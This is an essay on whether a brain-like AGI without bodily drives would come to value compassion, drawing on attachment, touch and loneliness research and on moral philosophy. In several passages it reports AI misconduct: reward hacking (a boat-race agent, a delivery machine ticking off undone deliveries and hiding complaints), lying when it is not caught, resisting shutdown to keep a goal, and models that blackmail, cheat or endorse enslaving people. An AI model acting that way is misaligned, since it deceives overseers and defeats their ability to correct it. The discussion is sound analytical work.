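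Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, describes the experiment that followed. Eight newborn monkeys each had a cage with two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and soft towelling, and the other was a cylinder of bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat. Four of the infants got milk from a bottle in the cloth mother, and the other four got it from the wire one. A device recorded how long each infant spent on each mother over 165 days.

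Infant monkeys fed by the wire mother drank as much and grew as fast as those fed by the cloth mother. Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment* reports that infants often spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and little more than one hour on the wire mother, whichever mother had the milk. Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* reports that the wire-fed infants stayed on the wire mother only as long as it took to feed.

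The four infants fed by the wire mother spent less time on her as they got older and more on the cloth mother, who had never fed them. If affection came from feeding, they should have grown fonder of the wire mother instead. They had presumably learned that she had the milk, and wanted to go to her when hungry. The hunger formula predicts that learned value, but the value didn't make her any use to them when they were frightened. When Harlow put a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum into the cage, infants fled to the cloth mother, regardless of which mother had fed them. After clinging to her for a while, they would turn to look at the bear, and some went over to it. Monkeys raised with only a wire mother got no comfort from her in a strange room. They ran to the wall, clasped their heads and rocked.

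The two mothers' different faces seem unlikely to explain the preference, though critics have raised the possibility. Harlow noticed that the monkeys began to examine their mothers' faces only at about three months, long after they had started climbing onto the cloth one. Warmth doesn't explain it either, because infants left a heating pad for an unheated cloth mother.

Harlow's second argument is less convincing. He argued that a preference learned through food fades quickly once the food stops, whereas infants separated from the cloth mother at about five and a half months remained strongly attached to her long afterwards. But in many of the follow-up tests they could cling to her again, so the reward had not stopped.

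The experiment is good evidence that soft contact is an innate reward, separate from food. An engineer who gave a machine only simulated hunger could therefore expect it to value whoever supplied its energy, but not to become attached to them as an infant would.

Attachment to a soft object prepared Harlow's monkeys poorly for adult life. In 1959 he called the infants' relationship with the cloth mother a full one, but as the monkeys grew up, he and his colleagues found that those raised without real mothers or playmates behaved strangely with other monkeys. Many of the females that later gave birth ignored or attacked their infants. These females presumably had the same innate circuits as other rhesus monkeys but lacked an ordinary upbringing, which counts against the hope that parental care will work as soon as its circuit is installed.

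### Nerve fibres for being stroked

Human skin has two kinds of nerve fibre for gentle touch. The fast ones carry signals at tens of metres a second and help a person find a key in a pocket. The slow ones, called C-tactile fibres, carry signals at about one metre a second, which is too slow for handling objects. They are found in hairy skin, such as on the forearm, and fire most when something moves across it at 1 to 10 centimetres a second. People find those speeds the most pleasant, and tend to choose them when they stroke a baby.

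In 2011 India Morrison and colleagues studied people from northern Sweden with an inherited condition that leaves them with fewer slow fibres. They stroked participants' arms with a soft brush at various speeds and asked how pleasant it felt. Healthy people liked the middle speeds best. The patients found these speeds less pleasant, and their ratings varied with speed in a different pattern. Participants also watched videos of other people being stroked and rated that touch. Each person's ratings of the touch they saw closely resembled their ratings of the touch they felt. Morrison and colleagues concluded that people judge what touch is like for others partly by what it is like for themselves.

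This resembles Danziger's finding about pain and has a similar weakness. The mutation also damages the nerves that carry pain, so the patients had grown up feeling both pain and caresses less. They could also rate a caress as looking less pleasant and still care just as much whether anybody gets one. A patient might hug her children often because she can see that they like it.

Kim has never been able to feel touch on her skin, yet she gets on well with other people. If human children could become attached only through soft touch, she should have had great difficulty. But she could see and hear her caregivers respond to her, whereas the cloth mother didn't respond to anything the infants did.

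### Company as a need with a set point

Touch may also help an animal know that it has company. If the need for company follows the same formula as hunger, the brain must estimate how much company the animal has had recently and compare that with a set point. An animal below the set point would feel bad and look for others, and one above it would prefer to be alone.

The need for company differs from hunger in a way that matters a great deal for a machine. After a day without food, the body contains less energy, and the blood carries signs of it. Nothing in the blood runs out when a friend leaves, so the brain has to work out from its senses whether anyone is there.

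*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the brain circuit that regulates the need for company in mice. The researchers used females because males tend to fight or mate when they meet. They housed each mouse alone for up to five days, then returned a former cagemate for ten minutes and measured how much the two interacted. The longer the mouse had been alone, the more time the pair spent together, with the effect levelling off at about five days. After five days alone, one hour of company was enough to satisfy the need.

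The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, which lies in the same part of the hypothalamus that is critical for retrieving young. The "isolation" neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as it had company. The "reunion" neurons did the opposite and could directly silence the isolation neurons. Switching on the isolation neurons with light made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the place where the neurons had been switched on, so the signal was unpleasant. Switching on the reunion neurons had roughly the opposite effects. This arrangement closely resembles the pairs of neurons that control hunger and fullness. It is unlikely to be the whole mechanism, because silencing the reunion neurons didn't make the mice any more sociable.

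Liu and colleagues then tested which sense mice rely on to detect company. They divided a cage with a perforated wall, so that sisters could hear and smell each other but couldn't touch. After three days the mice behaved as though they had been alone. A drug that dulls touch also made mice take longer to satisfy their need for company when reunited. Following Harlow, the researchers then gave mice a choice between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. Mice of one strain preferred the cloth tunnel after a day alone, but not when they lived in a group. After running through it 30 times they were less eager for company, and the soft touch reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of their isolation neurons. A second, less sociable strain showed no preference for cloth even after longer isolation.

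So a lonely mouse can partly satisfy its need for other mice with a piece of cloth. As with the birds that pecked for a taste of water, the reward depends on a signal that normally accompanies what the animal needs but can occur without it.

Mice genetically engineered to lose some of their touch nerves showed less interest in company after isolation than normal mice did. Liu and colleagues suggest that these mice were less sensitive to whether they had company in the first place. A machine that never had such touch sensors may therefore be more likely to have a weak need for company, or none, than a constant longing for it.

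The evidence for a regulated need is weaker in people. Tomova (2020) and her colleagues at MIT had 40 sociable adults spend ten hours alone, without phones, email or novels, and on another day go ten hours without food. Most felt lonelier after the day alone, and their craving for company averaged 66 on a scale of 100, against 80 for food after the fast. Each evening they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers.

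A small area of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, and more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. The difference for social pictures appeared only in the part of the midbrain that a separate reward task had picked out, not in the whole area as defined by anatomy. Compared with an ordinary day, the response to whatever people had gone without did not reliably rise. The response to the other thing fell, most clearly to food after isolation. Tomova and her colleagues think that deprivation narrows a person's interests to whatever is lacking, which would fit with hungry animals losing interest in sex.

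The team also trained a program to tell food pictures from flowers using the brain activity of fasting people, then tested it on telling social pictures from flowers after isolation. It was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it was also right 53 per cent of the time on the ordinary day. The experiment supports the idea that hunger and loneliness share some brain mechanisms, but the overlap it found was small.

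Company seems to help people even without touch, at least over a single day. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues, 2023), 30 women spent eight hours alone in a laboratory on several days, and on some of these days they had four half-hour calls with friends or family. Without the calls they were lonelier and more tired, and they lost about as much energy as on a day without food. The calls didn't fully replace being together, since the women's wish for company still rose during the day, though more slowly.

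During a COVID-19 lockdown, the same researchers found that their 87 participants felt lonelier on days when they talked to nobody, yet wanted company less than on other days, which the set-point idea doesn't predict. Stijovic and colleagues suggest that lonely people may come to see others as threatening. People who didn't feel like talking that day may also have simply made fewer calls. Tomova and her colleagues had likewise found that people who were already lonely craved company less after a day alone. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal studies, reports that isolation starts to have different and more harmful effects after about two weeks. A plain thermostat would keep the heating on however long the house stayed cold. The need for company seems to shut off, or to change its set point, which makes it harder to copy.

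The need for company and the comfort of touch are not themselves compassion. A lonely host may keep refilling a guest's glass because he can't bear her to leave, even though she has been trying to go home for an hour. He values her company the way a hungry person values bread. In Byrnes's circuit, however, the brain's rating of a person shifts towards "friend" when thoughts of them go along with feeling good. Thoughts of someone who regularly relieves your loneliness, or who held you when you were small, will often go along with feeling good. The need for company and the comfort of touch could then determine whom you feel compassion for, even if neither produces the compassion.

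### Children with bodies but no carers

By the end of the 1980s Romania had more than 100,000 children in state institutions. Many of them spent their days in cots, with one carer on shift for a dozen or more children. In 2001 the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began a randomised trial, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. They enrolled 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months from six institutions. Half were assigned to foster families and half stayed in ordinary state care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the project had to recruit and pay the families itself. The study also included a third group of children who had always lived with their own families.

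Because the children who went to families were chosen at random, later differences between the first two groups can't come from, say, foster parents picking the healthier children.

| | Stayed in state care | Placed in foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securely attached to main carer, age 3½ | 18% | 49% | 65% |
| Average IQ, age 4½ | 73 | 81 | 109 |

A securely attached child goes to a particular adult when upset, calms down and then returns to playing, much as the monkeys did with the cloth mother and the bear. Foster care closed most of the gap in attachment but only a small part of the gap in IQ. Children placed before about the age of two generally did better on both. The foster children also had less anxiety and depression than the children in state care, but were as likely to have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Their height and weight largely caught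 up with those of children raised in families, but their heads stayed smaller, and problems with planning and self-control lasted into later childhood.

A later follow-up, by Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues, measured something closer to compassion. When the children were about 12, it assessed their callous-unemotional traits, meaning weak guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Children who had started life in an institution scored higher on average than those who hadn't. Boys sent to foster care scored lower than boys left in state care, and the difference seemed to depend on how well their carers had responded when they were upset as small children. Girls showed no such benefit. Because only the boys in a group of 136 children showed the effect, it may be partly chance. But many of the children in state care had moved to families by then, which would tend to make foster care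 look less helpful than it was.

All these children had bodies that got hungry, cold and hurt, but many grew up with weaker attachments, and some with less concern for others. Bodily drives therefore aren't enough by themselves to produce the usual human values. The trial can't show which loss did the damage, because institutions deprived children of touch, conversation and a constant carer all at once. Kim, who has no sense of touch but had people who cared for her, has a normal social life. Harlow's monkeys had soft touch but nobody who responded to them, and they grew up badly. Both comparisons are imperfect, but together they suggest that a responsive carer matters more than the feeling of being held.

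### Which parts need a body?

Programmers could write a need for company as a single number that falls with time and rises with contact. This requires no living body, since even in animals the need tracks other individuals and not a substance inside the body. A machine with only text could count conversations as contact, just as the women in the laboratory got something from their phone calls. Deciding what counts as contact would be the hard part. In *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), NCCIH, the US health agency for complementary medicine, noted that researchers still didn't know how much contact, or what kind, satisfies the human need. If the rule were crude, a recorded voice might do for the machine what the cloth tunnel did for the mice. A machine in a care home might also wake a sleeping resident to talk because its number had fallen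 overnight.

Comfort from touch would be much harder to copy. Designers could give a robot arm pressure sensors and reward it for being stroked at three centimetres a second. This would produce a robot that liked being stroked, and it might seek the same reward by rubbing against objects. But the cloth mother ended the infant monkey's fear of the bear, along with the racing heart and tense muscles that go with fear. Copying that comfort would mean copying the alarm as well, and making it respond to touch as a frightened animal's does. For people, it also matters who is doing the touching, since the same caress from a stranger would be horrible.

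The parental route seems to depend least on having a body. A camera and a microphone can pick up a small face and a cry, and the carer needs no pain of its own. Pregnancy hormones aren't essential, since male rats can learn to look after pups. Whether Churchland's account allows parental care without a body depends on what she means by care for oneself extending to others. If the extension happened once, in evolution, designers could copy the result and leave out the self-care it came from. If each infant has to repeat it by first caring about itself, a machine with nothing to protect would have no starting point. Her argument is mainly about evolution, which is encouraging for people who have publicly called for AI to have maternal instincts.

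Harlow's female monkeys are less encouraging, because they had the evolved circuits and still neglected their young. If they did so because they lacked an upbringing, a machine might need one too, and a body could matter indirectly. A carer responds to a child's distress by feeding it, warming it or picking it up, and the child learns that other people can make things better. A machine that is never hungry, cold or frightened would have no such distress for a carer to relieve, so even if its designers surrounded it with kind people from the first day, their kindness might make no difference to it.

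## What a learner without these drives would come to value

Suppose an AGI with no body schedules deliveries for a town's food bank. A driver reports that his van has broken down and that eleven families will get no food tonight. The AGI has learned from medical research and many memoirs what a missed meal does to a child.

People who have thought about such a mind disagree sharply about what it would value. Byrnes thinks it would understand the families' hunger and not care. Some philosophers think nothing could matter to it, however well it behaved, because it has nothing of its own to lose. Millidge thinks a machine that learns from human language would also pick up human values. Some philosophers hold that a good enough reasoner could work out that it ought to help, whatever it wanted.

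### Understanding without caring

Knowledge alone wouldn't get a second van sent because, Byrnes argues, a chain of reasons has to end in something the listener already cares about. His early 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* adds an argument about machines that are very capable. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.) A machine that can start a company and run it for years can't be picking its actions at random. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, it must either copy what skilled people do or want certain outcomes and search for whatever brings them about. He expects a brain-like AGI to search. It will then lie if lying works, unless something in its reward counts against it.

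Adding a penalty may not help much. Byrnes expects a capable searcher to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose the food bank rewards its machine for every delivery with a tick beside it. The quickest way to deal with the broken van is to tick off eleven deliveries without making them. If the designers then penalise complaints, the machine could make the complaints form harder to find. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) has a similar example, in which someone secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would take no pride in following them.

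Simple systems already behave like this. A program trained to play a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Byrnes's human example is the sociopath. Clinicians more often call this psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and little guilt. The high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes knew could explain what honour or justice required without wanting to act on it. In the comments on his 2025 essay, he attributes this mainly to weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. He thinks the wish to dominate others comes from a separate drive, which may be strong in some of the same people.

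In a 2005 study, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues showed photographs of faces to ten criminal offenders with psychopathy and ten healthy men, and followed some of the faces with painful pressure. The healthy men began to sweat slightly when they saw those faces and to find them unpleasant. The men with psychopathy could say which faces came before the pain, but they did not start to sweat at them or dislike them.

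People with psychopathy get hungry and tired, and it hurts when they burn themselves. Their cases, like those of the children in Romania's institutions, suggest that a body with working needs is not enough to produce compassion, so an engineer who gave an AGI a simulated stomach could still end up with an indifferent machine. But the men in Birbaumer's study learned less from pain than most people do, so perhaps they care little about others partly because they never learned much from their own bodies. However, the prison inmates' brains responded normally when they imagined their own finger in the drawer, but not when they imagined somebody else's, which counts against this explanation. Both studies are narrow, and neither can show what caused the disorder.

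A human psychopath also has appetites that the food bank's machine would lack. One who cons his grandmother may enjoy winning and probably wants to spend the money. A machine with a curiosity drive and a reward for completed deliveries would have no desire to humiliate anyone. It would harm people only when they were in the way or when harming them was useful. The harm could still be severe, just as a developer who drains a pond can kill the frogs without hating them.

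Millidge gives a reason to doubt that a brain-like learner would be so ruthless. People learn from reward, yet apart from basic needs they don't seem to pursue anything very single-mindedly. He thinks this is because reward leaves the brain with a loose collection of habits that have worked before, without storing a fixed goal that they all serve. If so, an AGI that copied the brain's learning algorithm might be just as easygoing.

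Byrnes attributes the same fact to Approval Reward. When an eighteen-year-old who plans to be a doctor takes a chemistry class fifteen years before she sees any benefit, he thinks she does it because she already feels proud of the plan. He expects a planner without that pride to choose each step purely for its results. We can't tell from ordinary human behaviour which explanation is right, since nearly everyone has both the loose habits and the pride. The record of reward-driven programs supports Byrnes's explanation, though those programs were far simpler than a brain.

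### A machine with nothing to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that value begins with metabolism. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but a living thing has to keep taking in matter and energy or it will die. Because it can die, some things are good for it and others bad. John Haugeland similarly complained in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who have since developed Jonas's idea, hold that sugar matters to a bacterium that swims towards it, whereas a robot's goals matter only to its designers.

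People who hold this view claim that the machine feels nothing and that the families' hunger means nothing to it. They often also claim that a machine with nothing at stake will behave less caringly than one that has something to lose. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect the machine to send another van every time.

The claim about behaviour has a mixed record. Haugeland, writing about language, thought a system would need to care about itself to understand ordinary stories, which often involve feelings like shame and pride. Language models have no bodies, yet they now discuss such stories fluently. Haugeland's defenders can reply that the answers have meaning only for the people who read them. That may be true, but if the claim is compatible with any behaviour, the food bank can't use it to decide whether to trust its machine.

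A machine with a long-term goal would also have a practical reason to protect itself. Byrnes's example is an agent that wants to cure cancer. It would want to keep that goal until it succeeded, and would resist being switched off, because otherwise the work might never get done. Jonas's followers could say that this isn't real self-concern, since the machine would protect itself only for the sake of the goal. Its behaviour could still look much like self-preservation, and would include no concern for anybody else.

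Having something to lose doesn't make living things kind either. A bacterium can starve, but it has no compassion. So Jonas's condition could at most be necessary for caring about others. Probably the best argument that it is necessary is that a mind with no experience of things being bad for itself could label hunger "bad for the child" but couldn't grasp what that means.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence*, gives a reason to doubt that a drop in a machine's own reward could count as something bad for it. He compares two theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. In one, valence is a sort of command, such as "more of this!" In the other, which he prefers, valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature biologically. A machine without a biology would have nothing of that kind to represent. Its reward signal might represent the number of completed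 deliveries, and nobody knows whether a drop in that signal could amount to feeling bad.

Some researchers are still working on the assumption that the claim about behaviour is true. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Margaret Crable reports on University of Southern California research suggesting that AI may need a sense of personal vulnerability.

### Values learned from other people's words

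In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he describes as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, Millidge argues that culture is a source of human values. Hunger and thirst provide strong rewards but are easy to satisfy, and most people in rich countries meet these needs early in the day. Their innate drives give them little guidance about whether to visit an aunt or learn the cello. Millidge thinks they rely instead on the cortex's model of the world, which is built by learning to predict what they see, hear and read. Much of that model comes from language, and it includes a good idea of what a person like them should do.

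Children constantly hear adults judge one another's behaviour. Millidge argues that by learning to predict those judgements, children form clear concepts such as fairness and duty. These concepts are close to words such as "good" and "right", which already have strong positive valence, and valence tends to spread between neighbouring concepts. He thinks this is why people's opinions on unrelated political issues so often correlate.

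A simplified calculation shows how value could spread from one idea to another. Suppose an idea's value is the value of "right" multiplied by how close the idea is to "right", on a scale from 0 to 1. If "right" is worth 8 and "feeding strangers" has a closeness of 0.1, feeding strangers is worth 0.8. If a child hears the two together for years and the closeness rises to 0.6, feeding strangers is worth 4.8, even if the child has never gained anything from it.

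The cortex also sends signals back to the areas that issue reward. Millidge thinks this helps explain why people fear a snake but not a photograph of one. These signals might also let the brain reward itself for living up to an abstract idea. A learned value, unlike the student's fondness for the bakery, could then last after its original reward stopped, because the brain would supply a new one.

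Words can change what people care about. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes people who think of bees as little automatons until they read a blog post or their friends all start caring about bees. Millidge is hopeful about AGI because a machine that learned from human writing should form concepts of human values, and its designers could leave out the drives that often lead people to ignore those values. Such a machine could do what people say one should do, which is often better than what they actually do.

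But in the same calculation, "right" might be worth 0 to a machine with no innate interest in other people, and 0 times 0.6 is still 0. In Millidge's account, children get praise for showing the right values and disapproval for the wrong ones. Praise works on a child who already wants people to be pleased with her, a desire Byrnes would attribute to Approval Reward. Language may explain why one family serves guests first and another serves grandparents first, but not why either family would mind getting it wrong. The cortex's signals to the reward areas couldn't supply that concern either, because the cortex has no reason to reward an idea the learner doesn't care about.

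Shard theory, a related proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, has the same gap. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, the person develops what Pope and Turner call a shard, which here is a tendency, active in suitable situations, to value the friendship. A shard can become much richer than the reward that started it, but this one could form only because the smile was already rewarding.

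Millidge proposes that designers supply the missing value themselves by rewarding the machine whenever it acts on the right concepts. He thinks getting a machine to form concepts of human values will be the easy part, and he is most uncertain about getting reward to attach to those concepts. If he is right, a machine could learn from culture what its values should be, but somebody would still have to make it care about them.

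### Why language models may not settle it

Language models have no body and no childhood, yet they usually reply kindly when a user says their mother has died. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, identified patterns of activity in one of the company's models that corresponded to particular emotions. When the researchers artificially strengthened a pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone or cheat at a programming task in their tests. The pattern therefore affected what the model did as well as what it wrote about feelings. The study doesn't show that the model felt anything.

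Another experiment suggests that moral concepts in these models are related in roughly the way Millidge describes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave people. Training it in one kind of bad behaviour seems to have brought out others. The result also shows how easily a model's good conduct can break down.

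Byrnes accepts that language models behave, to some extent, as though they had Approval Reward, but he thinks they acquire this behavior by imitation. A language model learns to predict the next word in human writing, then uses the same predictions to write. If nurses' memoirs describe comforting frightened patients, a model that predicts them well will produce comforting words. The nurses had bodies and social instincts, and the model's writing will reflect their kindness whether or not the model has anything like those instincts.

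According to Byrnes, a brain can't learn in this way. When you predict what a friend is about to say, you are predicting sounds. To say it yourself, you have to send commands to your larynx, and no simple rule converts the sounds into those commands. Children do copy adults, but he thinks they need some motive to do so. A brain-like AGI could therefore read every nurse's memoir and predict perfectly what a nurse would do next, without being inclined to do it. Whether it comforted a frightened patient would depend on whether comforting people had led to reward.

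Designers might get around this by first training a brain-like AGI to imitate people and then letting it learn from reward, but the kindness it learned by imitation might not last. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever they had learned from human text.

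One reader objected that people also judge ideas by their results, and that social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might pick up that restraint along with their inventiveness. The reader also argued that today's models are a better guide to reward-driven learners than Byrnes allows, because developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on top of imitation. These models could be a good guide if they stay kind as the share of reinforcement learning grows. A learner that had never imitated anyone would still be a different case.

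### Could it reason its way to concern?

David Hume thought that reason alone could never make anyone care. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." Reason can show that the van bringing the children's food has broken down and that another one is free, but something else has to make you want the children to eat.

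Immanuel Kant disagreed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man whose own grief has left him unable to feel for others, but who still helps them because he sees that it is his duty. The food bank's machine might seem well suited to acting from duty, since it has no feelings to interfere.

Kant's best-known argument for helping others doesn't transfer well to the machine. He asks whether you could want everybody to act on the principle you are following. Kant admits that a world could exist in which everybody followed a comfortable man's principle of never helping anyone, but he says the man can't consistently want that world, because he will sometimes need help himself. This works for creatures that get ill and grow old. A machine needs electricity and repairs, but it might be able to arrange those by contract. A machine that needed little from anybody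 could want a world without help and not contradict itself.

A Kantian could argue instead that the machine must respect other reasoners because it values its own ability to reason. This argument doesn't require the machine to get hungry or grow old, but it works only if the machine values reasoning for its own sake. The machine might value reasoning only as a means of making deliveries.

Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) starts from a strong conviction most people share, that you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argues that if distance makes no moral difference, you should also give up comforts to save children far away. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares this sort of reasoning to an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go. But a machine that didn't care about the child in the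 pond could ignore the distant children too without being inconsistent.

Arguments like Singer's can change what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer reported in 2020 that university students who discussed the ethics of eating meat in class went on to buy less of it. The share of their campus meal purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, with no such fall among students who had discussed charity instead. Most of the students presumably already disliked the thought of animals suffering, so the experiment can't show whether an argument could have changed the behaviour of somebody who didn't.

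Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief can motivate by itself. Proctor (2010), in *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, defends a broadly Kantian account against Hume's followers. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* suggests that humans evolved concepts such as "ought" because making judgements with them let people shape their own motives, which helped them plan and cooperate. If so, reasoning about what one should do can influence what one wants. But evolution would have supplied this ability in humans, and an AGI would have it only if its designers or its training put it there.

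What a brain-like AGI without bodily drives would come to value depends more on how it selects its actions than on philosophy. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that every step of moral reflection relies on valence, which is how good or bad a thought seems to the person thinking it. A person thinks about a suffering child, notices that the thought seems bad, and weighs it against other thoughts by their valence. If the thought of the child had no valence, the person would have no basis for this reflection. A machine with this design could therefore conclude that it ought to help the child without being motivated to do so.

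The machine might still come to like following good arguments, since good arguments usually help it get what it wants, and that liking could extend to moral conclusions. This motive would probably be weak, because it would begin to shrink the first time that acting on a moral argument lost the machine a lot of reward. Reasoning seems much better at widening concern for others than at creating it, so even a small amount of built-in concern could make a large difference to what the machine came to value.

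### Six values without their drives

The table assumes a brain-like AGI that knows all about people but has no bodily or social drives. Designers could change any row by adding a suitable reward.

| Value | Drives behind it in people | Likely result without them | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Social circuits that draw on one's own bad feelings, and perhaps parental care | The machine knows who is suffering and has no wish to help | It helps while helping pays, and stops when it doesn't |
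| Aversion to suffering | Pain, nausea, cold, fear | Suffering is a fact about people, with whatever cost the designers assign to it | It trades an hour of someone's pain for a faster delivery |
| Fair sharing of food | Hunger, together with resentment of unfair treatment | Food is one more thing to distribute | It skips a remote family because two nearer ones raise the total |
| Rest | Fatigue and the need for sleep | Tired workers are a limit on output | It fills every shift up to the legal maximum |
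| Loyalty | Attachment and the need for company | Partners matter as long as they are useful | It drops an old supplier the day a cheaper one appears |
| Purity norms | Disgust | The norms are rules that other people happen to follow | It suggests things that harm nobody and appal everyone |

How a machine shared food would depend on exactly what its designers rewarded. In the hunger formula, the same meal earns more reward the hungrier the agent is. A machine rewarded for the hunger its meals relieved would therefore send the last box of food to the hungriest family, while one rewarded for each box delivered would value every box equally and send the last one wherever the trip was shortest.

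Fairness also involves resentment, which economists measure with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split ten pounds, and the other can accept or leave both of them with nothing. Many people refuse an offer of one pound, although refusing costs them a pound. A machine that cared only about the money would accept. After many rounds with the same partners, it might learn to refuse low offers because refusing gets better ones later. It would then look indignant, but it would still accept a low offer in a single game with a stranger.

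Byrnes compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long. He thinks both wants consist of positive valence but come from different innate drives, justice mainly from social drives and sitting down from drives that save energy. A manager with aching legs has an obvious reason to think of offering someone a chair. An AGI without a body would have to learn from records that standing for nine hours makes packers slower and more likely to quit, and would offer the chair for that reason. It might do so more reliably than a thoughtless manager, but it would also take the chair away if the records no longer showed those effects.

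Without loyalty, the machine would never favour a cousin for a job. Nautilus' *No, You Can't Feel Sorry for Everyone* reports that love of one's own group and hatred of others have the same origins and reinforce each other, so a machine that lacked the first might also lack the second. But people also count on loyalty when the evidence is against them. If someone accused a volunteer of stealing from the food bank, an old friend would hear her side before judging her, while the machine would immediately lower its estimate of her honesty and perhaps lock her out.

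Disgust probably evolved to keep people away from rotten food and disease, but people also apply it to conduct. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about a family who privately cook and eat their dog after a car kills it. Many people felt that this was wrong but struggled to say who was harmed. A machine without disgust would see no problem. It would be more tolerant of harmless oddities, but it might also propose delivering surplus food in a hearse because one was available.

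A learner without bodily drives might still pick up purity norms from people. A reader of Byrnes's *Social drives 2* argued that the wish for approval can sustain a norm but can't start one, and asked why people punish harmless things such as bad clothes. Byrnes suggested that the pattern starts with some non-social cause. For rules about food and bodies, disgust is a plausible one. Once people have such norms, a machine with something like Approval Reward could learn to avoid hearses because they upset the people whose approval it wants.

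### Where the machine might do better

Human compassion is unreliable partly because it is painful, and people can avoid the pain. Ben could avoid Zoe's bad news by leaving her message unread. Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 1* that people can also protect themselves by seeing a sufferer as less than a person, for example by focusing on a deformity and ignoring the face.

University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* reports that people who expected empathising with a member of a stigmatised group to exhaust them tended to dehumanise that person. The effect went away when the researchers suggested that empathising would be inspiring instead. A machine that was not strained by other people's distress would not have this reason to look away, and could give its fortieth call of the night as much attention as its first.

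The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites a 1995 experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness, who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. Participants could move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. About a third of those asked to stay objective did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

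Byrnes partly agrees with this, because strong sympathy for one person can lead someone to harm another. A machine that didn't share people's feelings might leave the list alone. It also wouldn't find a pretty child more deserving than a bad-tempered old man, or a flood in the next town worse than one on another continent. According to the Nautilus essay, it is psychologically impossible for human beings to feel compassion for every individual on Earth, but some of the limits behind that claim would not apply to a machine that could read a million case files in an afternoon.

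Bloom still wants people to care about others' welfare, though, and to reason carefully about how to improve it. He calls this rational compassion and wants it to replace shared feeling. His ideal helper would want the eleven families to eat. So only a machine that had acquired some concern for people in another way would have these advantages. An indifferent machine could leave the waiting list alone simply because it didn't care who was on it.

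A machine that learned what to care about from human writing could also pick up the bias that Bloom complains about. People write far more about some places and kinds of victim than others, and a learner that judged importance by what it had read would reproduce the pattern. Its managers would need to check whether families on streets the newspaper never covers were waiting longer for their boxes.

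## Simulated bodies and artificial needs

The food bank's machine never gets hungry, so its designers might give it a substitute for hunger. They could connect it to a simulated human body, with a stomach that empties and skin that hurts. Or they could give it needs that suit a machine, such as electricity, working parts and a cool processor. Engineers have built parts of both approaches, mostly for other reasons, and two researchers have tested whether agents with needs will share food.

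### Borrowing a human body

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough that it behaves like the original. Their design puts a simulated body between the emulated brain and a simulated world. The brain sends commands to virtual muscles, and the body sends back touch, sight and signals about its own condition. Without a body, the emulated hypothalamus would have no temperature or blood sugar to regulate.

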